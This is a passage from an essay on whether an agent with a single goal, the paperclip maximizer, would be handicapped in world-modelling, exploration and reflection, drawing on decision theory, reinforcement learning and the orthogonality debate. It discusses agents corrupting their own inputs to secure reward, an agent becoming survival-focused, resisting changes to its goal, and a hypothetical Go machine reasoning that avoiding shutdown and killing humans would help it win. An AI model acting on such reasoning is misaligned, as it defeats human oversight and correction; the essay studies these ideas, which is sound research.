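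The proof, like the one in the later paper, uses the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose an agent can use steel wire, which yields ten paperclips if it is clean and none if it is rusty, or coated wire, which always yields four. An experimenter announces that she will make the storeroom humid with probability q, and will otherwise clean the steel by hand. The agent should use the steel as long as its chance of being clean is above 40%. If x is the chance that steel stays clean in a humid storeroom, the chance of clean steel is (1 − q) + qx. If the agent switches to coated wire at q = 0.75, then 0.25 + 0.75x = 0.4, so it must take x to be 0.2. The switching point therefore reveals what the agent knows about the effect of humidity on steel, even though its utility function counts only paperclips.

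An agent that is close to optimal must still have an approximate causal model. If its performance falls only slightly short of optimal, the model's error is at most proportional to the shortfall. The model may miss weak causal links. The theorem doesn't apply to finely tuned environments, such as one in which a variable affects how much the score fluctuates but never its average.

This result also depends on demanding assumptions. The agent has to cope with interference in every variable in the environment, and in every combination of variables. Its decision must affect the score directly, without changing the environment, which rules out most of what happens in a factory. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this second restriction. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) report in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to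 sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and conclude that coping with new environments takes more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose that humidity and rust always change at the same step. An agent in that environment could plan for any goal if it knew how often each combination of the two follows each action, even if it didn't know which one causes the other. It would need to know that only if someone interfered with one of them.

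So an agent that wants only paperclips but stays competent through every change must know more about causes than an agent with thousands of goals in one unchanging factory. This counts against the view that narrow goals produce narrow knowledge. Richens and Everitt also prove that a complete causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility function over the variables it covers. The agent in the storeroom example would therefore know just as well how to produce rust.

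### Telling two factories apart

Yamin and colleagues prove a more modest result that also applies to an agent with a single goal. Their agent isn't told which environment it is in, so it has to work this out from experience. Suppose two factories look identical at the loading dock, but the left-hand machine bends wire into paperclips in one and ruins the wire in the other. An agent that does well in both must have noticed some difference between them on the way to the dock, and must still remember it. This is true even if its only goal is to make paperclips, because that goal requires different actions in the two factories.

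The theorem also shows how different the memories must be. Suppose that the agent makes ten fewer paperclips if it chooses the wrong machine, that it always reaches the dock, and that it discounts what happens there to 90% of its value. If its average score in each factory is within one paperclip of the best possible, it can choose the wrong machine at most 1/(0.9 × 10), or about 11%, of the time. Someone who could read its memory at the dock could then tell which factory it was in at least about 89% of the time, if the two factories were equally likely.

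The agent can forget any difference between the factories that never affects what it should do. To show that its memory also contains the transition probabilities, Yamin and colleagues have to add goals that test its predictions one step ahead. They also have to assume that its memory holds enough information to estimate each action's value for those goals.

### From a hard goal to a general model

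These results may not prove that a paperclip maximizer needs a general world model, but one can use them to argue for it. Making as many paperclips as possible is hard, and a hard goal has many subgoals. An agent that is competent at many goals has an accurate world model, so a competent paperclip maximizer should have one too.

The last step is an inference that none of the theorems establishes. In the theorem about many goals, the agent must handle any goal it is given, whereas a paperclip maximizer chooses its own subgoals and can avoid the ones it would be bad at. If it is unsure how well one machine works, it can use another, so its knowledge of the first is never tested. The proof also relies on peculiar goals that hardly any plan for making paperclips would include, such as running a machine fifty times and getting at most 24 good clips.

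An agent that wants paperclips for decades will see its environment change many times, and habits that suited last year's factory will not be enough. It probably needs to know the causes of whatever affects its output, which over decades include a good deal of chemistry, economics and human behaviour. How much it needs to know depends on how much its surroundings change and how close it has to come to the best possible result. Nobody has proved how much knowledge is needed for anything as complicated as a real factory.

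None of this gives the paid agent an advantage, because the theorems imply that it needs the same knowledge to make as many paperclips in the same conditions. They show only what a competent agent must already know, not whether a single-goal agent would make the effort to learn it.

### MuZero and models that predict only what pays

Millidge is still right that training on one reward can narrow a world model. The best-known example is MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019. Unlike AlphaZero, it has to learn its own substitute for the rules of the game. It turns the current position into an internal state and predicts how that state will change after each possible move. From each state, it also predicts the immediate reward, the eventual result and which moves are worth considering.

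MuZero's training corrects errors only in its predictions, so its internal states need not resemble a chessboard and can leave out anything that doesn't help to predict reward or choose moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in 2020 that MuZero still matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

Grimm, Barreto, Singh and Silver developed the theory behind such models in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Two models are value-equivalent if they give the same estimates of value for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of ways to score states. A model of a steelworks that leaves out the colour of the walls might be equivalent to a complete one for every policy the manager would consider. Here too, a model has to capture more of the world as the sets grow. Fewer models qualify, until only a correct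 model of the environment remains.

Leaving things out of a model can make planning less useful. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (2023), by He, Moerland, de Vries and Oliehoek, reports that MuZero's model was poor at estimating how well unfamiliar policies would do, which limited how much planning with the model could improve the agent's play. MuZero partly avoided the problem because its search favoured the moves it already tended to make, where its model was more accurate.

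This could be a defect under the paid-agent test. The best way to make paperclips may be one the agent has never tried, and the agent might not recognize it if its model is reliable only for actions close to what it already does. But the defect comes from what the model was trained to predict, and a designer can change that without giving the agent a second final goal. Dreamer, a system that Hafner, Pasukonis, Ba and Lillicrap described in 2023, learns to reconstruct its observations as well as predict rewards, including details that have no bearing on reward. When its designers removed parts of the training in turn, they found that its performance depended more on learning to reconstruct observations than on learning to predict rewards. Dreamer still chose its actions for the reward they would bring, but it earned more reward because its world model had also learned about other things.

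More recent work has not settled how much a model should leave out. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, judges world models by the quality of the decisions they make possible, and notes that an agent's own experience improves its model most in the situations where its decisions matter. This standard is sensible for a single-goal agent as long as the same situations continue to matter. If the weather has never affected production, an agent that ignores the weather can have a good model by this standard, but the model will no longer be good once a flood disrupts production.

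### The delusion box

So far the agent has had no reason to damage its own knowledge. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes agents that do have a reason. Ring and Orseau imagine a device, the delusion box, that can change anything an agent perceives of its environment. The agent decides how to program the box. They consider four idealized agents, all modelled on AIXI and each with a different goal.

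- The reinforcement-learning agent wants a high reward signal, so it programs the box to show it the highest possible reward.
- The goal-seeking agent wants its observations to show that it has reached a certain goal, so it programs the box to produce those observations.
- The prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its observations correctly, so it has the box show it something perfectly predictable.
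- The knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that teach it as much as possible about its environment. The box can show it only what it has already chosen to see, so it has no lasting use for the box.

All four agents have a single goal, and three of them corrupt their own inputs. As with reward hacking, these three succeed by their own standards, and their behavior is not a sign of confusion. The reinforcement-learning agent may still need to stay well informed about some things. Once the box guarantees its reward, it can lose that reward only by being destroyed or altered. Ring and Orseau conclude that under reasonable conditions it would behave like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

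How a paperclip maximizer would use the box depends on how its goal is defined. If it wants its camera to show as many paperclips as possible, it will program the box to show it images full of paperclips and may never make another real one. If it wants actual paperclips, it can predict that false images would cause it to make fewer, so it has a strong reason to keep its inputs accurate. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proposes a design along these lines, in which the agent first infers the state of its environment from its observations and then applies its utility function to that state. Adding more goals would not have the same effect, because an agent with fifty goals, each defined as a pattern in its own observations, would program the box to show it all fifty patterns.

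## Whether an agent with one goal explores and plans well

A paperclip maximizer that wants real paperclips has good reason to keep its inputs accurate, but it won't learn much from them if it never tries anything new. People try new things partly because they are curious, they enjoy playing, and repetition bores them. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* suggests that information matters so much to long-term reward that people have come to value seeking it for its own sake. It describes boredom as a signal that helps people balance exploration (sampling new actions) against exploitation (repeating actions with known benefits). An agent without these feelings would have to calculate the balance, and it might explore too little.

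Yudkowsky would reply that if someone can name a better policy, a capable agent would find it too. This reply assumes that the agent can roughly estimate the value of exploring. A theorem in decision theory explains how it could, at least when it knows which options it has.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that waiting for free information before making a decision never lowers expected utility. He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A bettor can estimate a horse's chance of winning from the fact that the champion jockey is riding it, or from everything known about the race. Each probability is correct relative to its evidence, so Ayer asked why anyone should prefer the second.

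Torsell (2024) sets out the proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Suppose an agent can choose an action now or run a free test first. Let p(k) be the probability that the test gives result k, and let V(a, k) be the expected number of paperclips from action a if the result is k.

1. Without the test, the agent has to pick one action for all cases. Action a has an expected yield of the sum over k of p(k) × V(a, k).
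2. With the test, the agent can pick the best action for each result. Its expected yield is the sum over k of p(k) × the highest V(a, k) that any action offers.
3. For each result, that highest value is at least as large as V(a, k) for any particular action.
4. The sum in step 2 is therefore at least as large as the sum in step 1, even if a is the best single action.

The two sums are equal only if one action is best whatever the test shows. Otherwise the agent expects to gain from the test.

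Ramsey wrote a similar proof before Good, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note published sixty years after his death. Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to evidence that leaves an agent unsure of what it has observed. Good also applied his theorem to evidence an agent already has, by treating checking one's own records as another observation. A paperclip maximizer therefore has reason to use everything it knows about a problem, as long as looking it up takes almost no time or effort.

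### What a test is worth

Suppose a known process makes 100 paperclips from a batch of wire. An untried process would make 200 with probability 0.3 and 40 with probability 0.7, for an average of 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 40 = 88. An agent that cannot test the new process should stay with the known one.

Suppose a free test would reveal the new process's yield. The agent would switch if the yield was 200 and otherwise keep its 100, so its expected yield would rise to 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 100 = 130. The test is worth 30 paperclips, and the agent should be willing to give up to that many to run it.

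If the new process could make only 90 or 60 paperclips, no test result would change what the agent did next, so the test would have no value to it. A curious agent might run the test anyway and enjoy finding out, but it would not make any more paperclips.

Often the only way to test a process is to use it. Trying the first untried process on one batch yields 88 paperclips on average, 12 fewer than the usual 100. After that the agent knows the yield and can expect 130 from every later batch. With only one batch left, it should not experiment. With two, it expects 88 + 130 = 218 paperclips if it experiments and 200 if it doesn't. With a thousand, the expected gain from experimenting is about 30,000. An agent that counts paperclips over the lifetime of the universe has a very long time to use what it learns, so it has a strong reason to explore early.

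### Where the theorem fails

Good's theorem assumes that getting information takes no time or resources, but any real agent needs time and computing power to think. The maximizer and the paid agent therefore both need a rule of thumb for when to stop thinking.

Looking can also have effects besides providing information. The owner of an ore field may raise the price on seeing the maximizer's surveyors. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a stranger case, in which someone must choose between a black box and a white box and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she predicted that the person would look, and $2 in the white box if she predicted that they wouldn't. The person thinks the two predictions equally likely. Without looking, they would take the white box, which they expect to hold $1 on average. If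 they looked, they would become confident that the predictor had foreseen it and would take the black box, which before looking they expect to hold only 50 cents on average. They should therefore refuse to look, at least if they judge actions only by what those actions cause.

The same essay describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography and could learn who the villain is before choosing. Knowing would spoil the novel, so the reader does better without the information. This exception applies to agents whose wants concern their own knowledge or ignorance. A maximizer of real paperclips has no such wants, but a paid agent that loved suspense might rationally refuse some free information. However, an agent whose only goal was to be surprised could have reason to avoid learning a great deal.

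The last exception concerns risk. Suppose the test of the untried process uses no resources but is right only 80% of the time. The agent wrongly switches to the new process with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and makes 40 paperclips instead of 100. It rightly switches with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and makes 200. In the remaining 62% of cases it keeps the old process and makes 100. Its expected yield is 0.24 × 200 + 0.14 × 40 + 0.62 × 100 = 115.6, which is more than the 100 it would make without the test, so a paperclip maximizer would still want the test.

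Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that it can be rational to refuse evidence when the risk of being misled outweighs the likely gain. Her argument concerns agents that weight bad outcomes more heavily than their probability alone would. One such agent might start from the worst possible yield and add each successive improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. It would value the test at 40 + 0.86² × 60 + 0.24² × 100, or about 90, and prefer a certain 100. If it ran the test and got a favourable result, it would adopt the new process, which would then be worth about 104 to it, so it can avoid the gamble only by not running the test. An agent that ranks actions by their average yield never refuses evidence for this reason. Whether an agent weights risk doesn't depend on how many goals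 it has.

### Yudkowsky on boredom

Yudkowsky applies the same economics to boredom in *In Praise of Boredom*, a January 2009 essay that MinibearRex later summarized. People want a steady supply of a particular kind of novelty. They don't tire of breathing or thinking, but they do tire of replaying the same level of a video game, even if the pixels change shade. Yudkowsky argues that a rational agent need not share this trait, even though every agent has to balance exploring against exploiting. Evolution may have given people boredom so that they would explore, but they now want novelty for its own sake, and an agent that valued exploration only as a means would explore differently.

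He expects a paperclip maximizer to spend some of its resources searching for better ways to gather materials and make paperclips, and the rest repeating the best method found so far. The search would take a large share of resources early on. As improvements became rarer, the agent would think less and produce more, until it was repeating one procedure almost all the time. He also thinks reasoning about what might work is usually a better way to explore than trying things at random.

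The thousand-batch example has this same pattern, since nearly all the benefit of a test comes from the batches that follow it, though to a human the pattern looks like a mind that has gone dull. One reader of the essay suggested that people also need boredom because they have many wants, and something has to make them leave one and attend to the next. An agent with one final goal has less use for boredom of this kind.

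The agent could still stop exploring too soon. In 6% of cases, the new process is better but the 80% test gives an unfavourable result, and an agent that took this result as final would use the worse process forever. A person might reconsider the new process out of boredom, and the agent would do so by calculation if it had enough time left. After an unfavourable result, the new process still has about a 10% chance of being better. Trying it on one batch would lose about 45 paperclips on average but raise the expected yield of every later batch by about 10, so the trial is worthwhile if at least five more batches will follow.

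All these calculations depend on the probabilities the agent starts with. A strong enough initial bias can keep even AIXI from exploring. A taste for novelty would partly protect an agent against bad starting probabilities.

### Exploration in agents trained only on reward

Experiments with trained agents offer some evidence on whether pursuing only reward leads to exploration. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter language model to choose actions for their reward, with no bonus for exploring. In one task, the model repeatedly chose among the three arms of a slot machine, each with a fixed probability of giving a reward. After every round, a new machine had a 1 in n chance of replacing the old one. On their scale, 0 is the average score of random choices and 1 is the score of an agent that knows the best arm.

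With machines that lasted 30 rounds on average, the trained agent scored 0.70. Thompson sampling, a standard method that tries each arm in proportion to how likely it seems to be the best, scored 0.61. When a new machine arrived every round, the agent scored 0.04, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. What it learned about one machine did not help with the next, so exploring had no value, as with testing the process that yields 90 or 60. The agent also did no better than chance when its memory held only a few rounds. Results were similar in a second task, in which the agent had to find its way across a small grid with holes in it.

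Rentschler and Roberts trained these agents on records of random actions and gave them more random experience before each test, so the agents did not have to discover for themselves that exploring is useful. They used this initial exploration to learn when to explore further. That is good evidence that exploring can be an instrumental habit, but it does not show how an agent would acquire the habit if it had only its own choices to learn from.

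*A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) comes closer to that case. Its robot arm was given one picture of a block in the left-hand bin and had to make the scene match it. It received no demonstrations and no reward, even for success. It learned to move its hand, then to push the block, then to close its gripper and pick the block up, and it was exploring in a directed way long before it first succeeded. Once it could reach the goal reliably, it explored less, as Yudkowsky would expect. The paper acknowledges that the method looks as if it should explore terribly and that there is no clear theoretical explanation for why it works, so it is hard to say how far the result would extend to harder goals.

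Giving an agent curiosity as a further goal does not guarantee good exploration. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) judges exploration by how well an agent's experience could substitute for the experience it would have had by acting differently. The paper constructs a simple environment where an agent that maximizes any of several standard curiosity rewards, including rewards for visiting rarely seen states and for meeting surprises, misses information it could have gained by acting differently. It also identifies conditions under which these rewards do work. An agent that strongly values novelty might therefore explore a great deal and still learn less of what it needs than an agent that explores for a purpose.

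Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, compared adults, children and AI agents in Crafter, an open-ended survival game. As human players progressed, the variety of situations they reached consistently rose, and so did their empowerment, which is roughly how much their actions could affect what happened next. Information gain was not as consistently related to progress. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Being able to affect what happens is useful for nearly any goal, so a paperclip maximizer would have reason to seek empowerment even if it didn't enjoy it. The researchers also found preliminary signs that children explored better when they talked to themselves, particularly when they stated a goal. If that holds up, even play may depend partly on having a goal.

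### When the objective misleads the search

The strongest objection to a single goal comes from work on evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by copying and varying the best ones. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that rewarding progress towards an objective can stop a search from ever reaching it. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when its wearer pulls. To get out, the wearer must first push the fingers further in, which looks like moving backwards. A search that keeps only what seems closest to success will discard such steps, which Lehman and Stanley call stepping stones.

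They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze, where dead ends led close to the goal. One version of the search rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, as measured in a straight line. The other, called novelty search, ignored the goal and rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new. It scored each robot like this:

novelty = average distance from where the robot finished to the nearest places where other robots had finished

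The search compared each robot with others in the current population and with an archive of earlier robots that had behaved unusually. A robot scored low if it stopped in a crowded dead end and high if it reached an empty part of the maze, even one further from the goal. As a check, Lehman and Stanley also ran the search with randomly assigned scores.

| Maze | Novelty search | Search by distance to goal | Random scores |
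|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls missing | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 4 instead of 3 for the search by distance in the hard maze.) In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the search by distance about 56,000. In the hard maze, the measure of progress helped no more than chance.

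The same methods then evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. Controllers from novelty search walked 4.0 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for those rewarded for distance. More than 40% of the runs that rewarded distance settled on gaits of fewer than four steps.

These experiments are old and small, but others have built on them. Lehman and Stanley report that Mouret replicated the maze result in 2009 with a different evolutionary method. In his version, rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest, while rewarding both novelty and progress found more exact ones. Velez and Clune (2014), in *Novelty search creates robots with general skills for exploration*, moved networks that had solved the hard maze into a new one and measured how much of it they covered. They concluded that the networks had learned general exploration skills as well as how to solve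 one maze. Language models may show a related effect, since training on a reward can make their answers less varied.

### What the mazes show about single goals

The losing search in the maze had a single objective, but it also had a bad measure of progress. It scored robots by their straight-line distance from the end of the maze, so a robot could score well while stuck on the wrong side of a wall. If the score had been the remaining distance along the corridors, the dead ends would not have scored so well. A paperclip maximizer that could model walls would know that straight-line distance was misleading, and its goal gives it no reason to trust that measure. Evolutionary search has no such model and cannot look ahead.

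Lehman and Stanley answer that the more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to find a measure that rewards the right steps. For example, nobody can measure the distance along the corridors of an unmapped maze. Agents that plan face the same problem, because a planner that cannot search all the way to its goal has to judge unfinished plans by how promising they look.

Their review of other research contains a better argument for having several goals. A search that is stuck on one objective may still make progress on another, and that progress may help it get unstuck. A paid agent that studied music as well as manufacturing might find something useful to both this way. But the review also reports that splitting one objective into several can make a problem either easier or harder, and that searches with several objectives get stuck too.

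Novelty search can fail too. When the maze was missing two outer walls, robots could finish somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, and novelty search did not do significantly better than the search by distance. Novelty search also depends on somebody deciding which differences count. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by where it finished, which suits a navigation task. When they described robots only by how far from the goal they finished, so that opposite corners of the maze could count as identical, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Someone looking for better ways to make paperclips would similarly have to decide whether a new alloy is more interesting than a new colour of packaging, and the goal makes one more relevant than the other.

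### Novelty as a means

A single-goal agent can run a novelty search. It could set up a workshop that rewards new processes only for being unlike the old ones, and check every result for its effect on paperclip production. Lehman and Stanley's program had the same structure. It chose robots by novelty alone, but also checked whether each one had reached the goal, so that the search could stop when one did. Lehman and Stanley wanted a robot that solved the maze, and used novelty as a means to get one. They also warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better, and suggest using an objective to refine what it finds.

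The agent only has to estimate how often work like that in the workshop turns out to be useful, as with the habit of digging at odd patches of ground. This is a reply to the objection that the agent must first expect the workshop to be useful, and that the most valuable discoveries may be impossible to foresee.

Suppose the workshop takes 2% of the agent's resources, and its only possible benefit is a discovery that doubles output early on. The workshop raises expected output if the chance of such a discovery is more than about 2%, because 0.98 × 1.02 is about 1. An agent that had read the history of industry might well estimate a higher chance.

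An agent that wrongly put the chance as low as 1% would close the workshop, and would then get no more results from it that could correct the mistake. It might still learn of the mistake from a rival's success, if it had rivals. A curious agent would keep the workshop open because it liked the work, and so would be protected against this error. In a field where nothing remained to be discovered, it would lose 2% of its paperclips every year to the same curiosity.

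## Whether an agent that reflects would keep a trivial goal

An agent that can study physics and explore odd ideas can presumably think about itself too. A person who had spent forty years making paperclips would probably ask eventually whether it was worth doing. On the fourth view, any mind clever enough to cover the Earth in paperclip factories would ask the same question and then give up paperclips. If something kept it from asking or from acting on the answer, that would be a fault in its self-reflection, like the blind spot that Yudkowsky admits would refute strong orthogonality.

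### The intelligence needed to outwit people

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that warnings about superintelligent AI rely on two meanings of "intelligence". In their reconstruction, the usual argument has two premises: (1) superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and (2) any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Together these seem to imply that AI could wipe out humanity. The first premise is about general intelligence, meaning human intelligence and more of it. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a goal that comes from outside. Müller and Cannon accept each premise in its own sense of "intelligence". They deny that the conclusion follows, because they think an agent with enough general intelligence to escape human control could also judge its goals.

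Go programs already play far better than any human, and they endanger nobody because they deal only with the board. A dangerous one would have to notice that it needs electricity, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon call this moving to a wider frame, and compare it to the difference between a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose one battle to win the war.

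Müller and Cannon then imagine a Go program with superhuman instrumental intelligence and list the thoughts it might have. People who fear such a machine expect it to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that stabbing a person hurts or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They think a machine that recognizes the relevance of its power supply should also recognize the relevance of questioning its goals. People question their goals, sometimes revise them, and act accordingly.

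The paperclip maximizer has to deal with strikes, floods and tariffs, so it needs a frame about as wide as a human manager's, and a defender can't answer Müller and Cannon by making it narrow-minded. But their army example supports less than they want, because the general keeps widening the frame only to win the war and never asks whether the war is worth winning. They come closer with the example of an adult who lets a young child win at chess because the point was for both to enjoy the game. But the adult gives up one aim for another they already had, and the paperclip maximizer has no second final goal.

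### Moral truths and mathematical ones

Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks of them. On this view, an agent might discover a reason to change its goal that does not depend on anything it currently wants, which is the kind of reason missing from the chess example.

Moral realists argue by analogy with mathematics and logic. A paperclip maximizer would need calculus to build its factories, and it would know that there can be no married bachelors. A mind learns such truths by reasoning rather than through its senses. If moral truths are similar, a mind that reasons far better than any human should discover them too, since it would be strange for it to master every other subject and remain ignorant of this one. It would see that happiness, unlike paperclips, is worth pursuing. Parfit's hedonist, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays,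 would likewise see that the day of the week makes no difference to whether pain matters.

The comparison with mathematics has a weak point. A mathematical mistake often leads to a contradiction, which a careful reasoner can find. Ranking worlds by how many paperclips they contain leads to no contradiction, so a maximizer that checked its goal for consistency would find no fault. Moral realists reply that reasoning does more than remove contradictions, and that people sometimes come to grasp a moral truth that their earlier views didn't imply. Philosophers still disagree about whether the realists are right.

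Some evidence also comes from psychology. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* reports that the philosopher Peter Railton connects intelligence with moral thinking, partly because psychopaths have cognitive deficits. Railton suggests that learning to respond to the morally relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, engineers could not easily remove an intelligent machine's moral responses without impairing the rest of its problem-solving, and that impairment would be a cognitive defect under the paid-agent test. Railton's view is compatible with Bostrom's thesis because it would make an amoral superintelligence unlikely but not impossible.

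Psychopaths are weak evidence about machines because they have human brains, in which the two abilities normally develop together. A single cause might damage both abilities even if neither depends on the other. "Responding" to a morally relevant feature can also mean either noticing it or caring about it. A maximizer that buys steel and hires workers has to notice cruelty, because cruelty leads to strikes and lawsuits. Railton's hypothesis poses a problem for the maximizer only if a mind can't learn to notice such things reliably without also coming to care about them.

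### Knowing what is good and being moved by it

The dispute is over whether knowing that something is good leads an agent to want it. Dung points out that orthogonality is a thesis about final goals and is compatible with any amount of moral knowledge. A superintelligence might want only paperclips even if it wrote better ethics papers than any human and could answer every question about what it ought to do.

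Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out what a realist would need to close the gap:

- Moral realism: there is an objectively true morality.
- Moral cognitivism, in a strong form: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
- Moral internalism, also in a strong form: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows it will act on it.

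He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Without the last part, a Go machine could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, and even that the Ten Commandments were the true morality, and do it anyway because it cares only about Go.

Philosophers disagree about these claims. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true) accepted or leaned towards realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

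Dung argues that even a strong internalism would not make a superintelligence moral. The usual counterexample to internalism is the amoralist, who can say correctly what is right, perhaps as a professor of moral philosophy, but has no motivation to do it. Strong internalists accept that such people exist, but say that they aren't sincerely judging anything to be right and are only using the word as others use it. Strong internalists would likewise say that a machine that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips had never made a genuine moral judgement.

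It also wouldn't show a cognitive defect, as long as the machine still predicted correctly what people would say and do about morality. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about definitions of intelligence that require reasonable goals. If an agent can build a shell of machinery around a star, refusing to call it intelligent doesn't make it any less able to do so.

What would refute orthogonality is a claim about what actually happens in minds: that knowledge of what is right motivates anything that has it. Yudkowsky calls this "universalist moral internalism" and says he knows of nobody familiar with the more advanced arguments who still defends it. (He is hardly a neutral judge of who is familiar with them.)

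If that claim were true, the paperclip maximizer would fail the paid-agent test, because only a blind spot could keep it making paperclips. The paid agent would also want to do good, but it could do a lot of good with its pay, so it would have a strong moral reason to continue. The fourth view is therefore coherent and identifies a real disadvantage, but it depends on a strong claim about motivation that has little evidence to support it.

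### Reflecting without revising

Müller and Cannon consider four ways to explain why a highly intelligent agent might keep a bad goal:

- It cannot reflect on its goals.
- It can reflect on them, but doesn't.
- It reflects on them, but never revises them.
- It revises them, but doesn't act on the revised goals.

They reject all four, because people sometimes reflect, revise and act. Häggström accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do whatever humans can do. He also thinks it would act on whatever goals it had, because an AI's goals just are what it acts to achieve. He thinks it is an open question whether a superintelligence would often reflect on its final goal, and that the answer may depend on its design. When it did reflect, he thinks, it would almost always leave the goal as it was.

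Yudkowsky explains why with a story about Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill. If Gandhi knows what the pill does, he refuses it, because he expects that he would then murder people, which he now regards as bad. He would be pleased with the murders afterwards, but that doesn't affect his decision.

A paperclip maximizer that considered preserving ecosystems instead would also have to compare the two goals by its current standard, the number of paperclips. Switching would almost certainly lead to fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal, even though it had asked the question and understood it.

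The argument from the pill doesn't depend on relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, though Müller and Cannon suspect that defenders of orthogonality are relying on it. Even if murder is objectively wrong, a contented murderer could still refuse a pill that would make him gentle, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses his.

Häggström also argues that the Go machine can consider thoughts that seem closed to it, such as whether killing all humans has negative utility. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false when the number of wins stays the same, and a clever machine rejects it as it would reject any other false claim, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the phrase means more suffering, the machine may agree that the claim is true but not be motivated by it.

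### Why people are different

People do change their goals, and this still needs an explanation. Dung suggests that a machine's final goal may be less like a human ambition than like the drive to breathe or eat, which people don't revise. Hunger strikers override the drive to eat, though presumably they still feel it. Dung also thinks machines may differ from us because training can set their goals separately from their abilities. For example, the same learning method can make a system excellent at maximizing almost any video game score, however silly. He leaves open whether training on just any reward could produce abilities broad enough for a superintelligence.

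Häggström attributes much of our flexibility to confusion. People don't know what their final goals are, or whether they have any, so they try one way of life after another until something suits them. A superintelligence that knew exactly what it wanted would not need to search. On this account, people who change their goals aren't showing superior insight, though some may be.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't abandon paperclips once it saw that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must always have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal", not to maximize paperclips. He later conceded that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, which is the point in dispute.

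The concession affects what the paperclip maximizer can establish about minds that learn, though not the maximizer itself, which by definition never changes its goal. Taylor's argument that thinking itself can reshape wants would apply to an agent that merely started out wanting paperclips, and the example of Gandhi's pill doesn't show that such an agent has a fixed standard for judging every later change. Gandhi also makes a deliberate choice about a pill whose effect he knows. An agent whose goal shifts slightly each time it adopts a better concept of wire never faces such a choice.

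### The timing problem

Goal preservation is usually listed among the instrumental goals that almost any agent has reason to pursue. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires it. They distinguish means-rationality, taking the means that one's goals require, from ends-rationality, which involves questioning the goals themselves. They set ends-rationality aside because an agent that questions its goals could obviously abandon them. They claim that even an agent with only means-rationality may drop its goal without making a mistake.

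In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press it.

1. On the first day she has the goal and does the painting that it requires that day.
2. On the second day she leaves the wall half painted, but she no longer wants it blue.
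3. Means-rationality demands only that she take the means to goals she has.
4. So, they argue, there is no time at which she violates it.

Someone who wants to run a marathon but refuses to train is inconsistent, and can fix this either by training or by giving up the goal. If giving up a goal is a legitimate way to resolve an inconsistency, it seems strange to call it irrational.

A natural objection is that Marian acts irrationally when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue and knows that it won't be blue unless she keeps wanting it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this. They agree that it is normally irrational to give up means one will need later, but they make an exception when the thing given up is the goal itself, because the resulting failure comes only after one no longer has the goal. In the discussion of the paper, one critic replies that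 irrationality consists in not taking a necessary means, whether or not one later counts as having failed.

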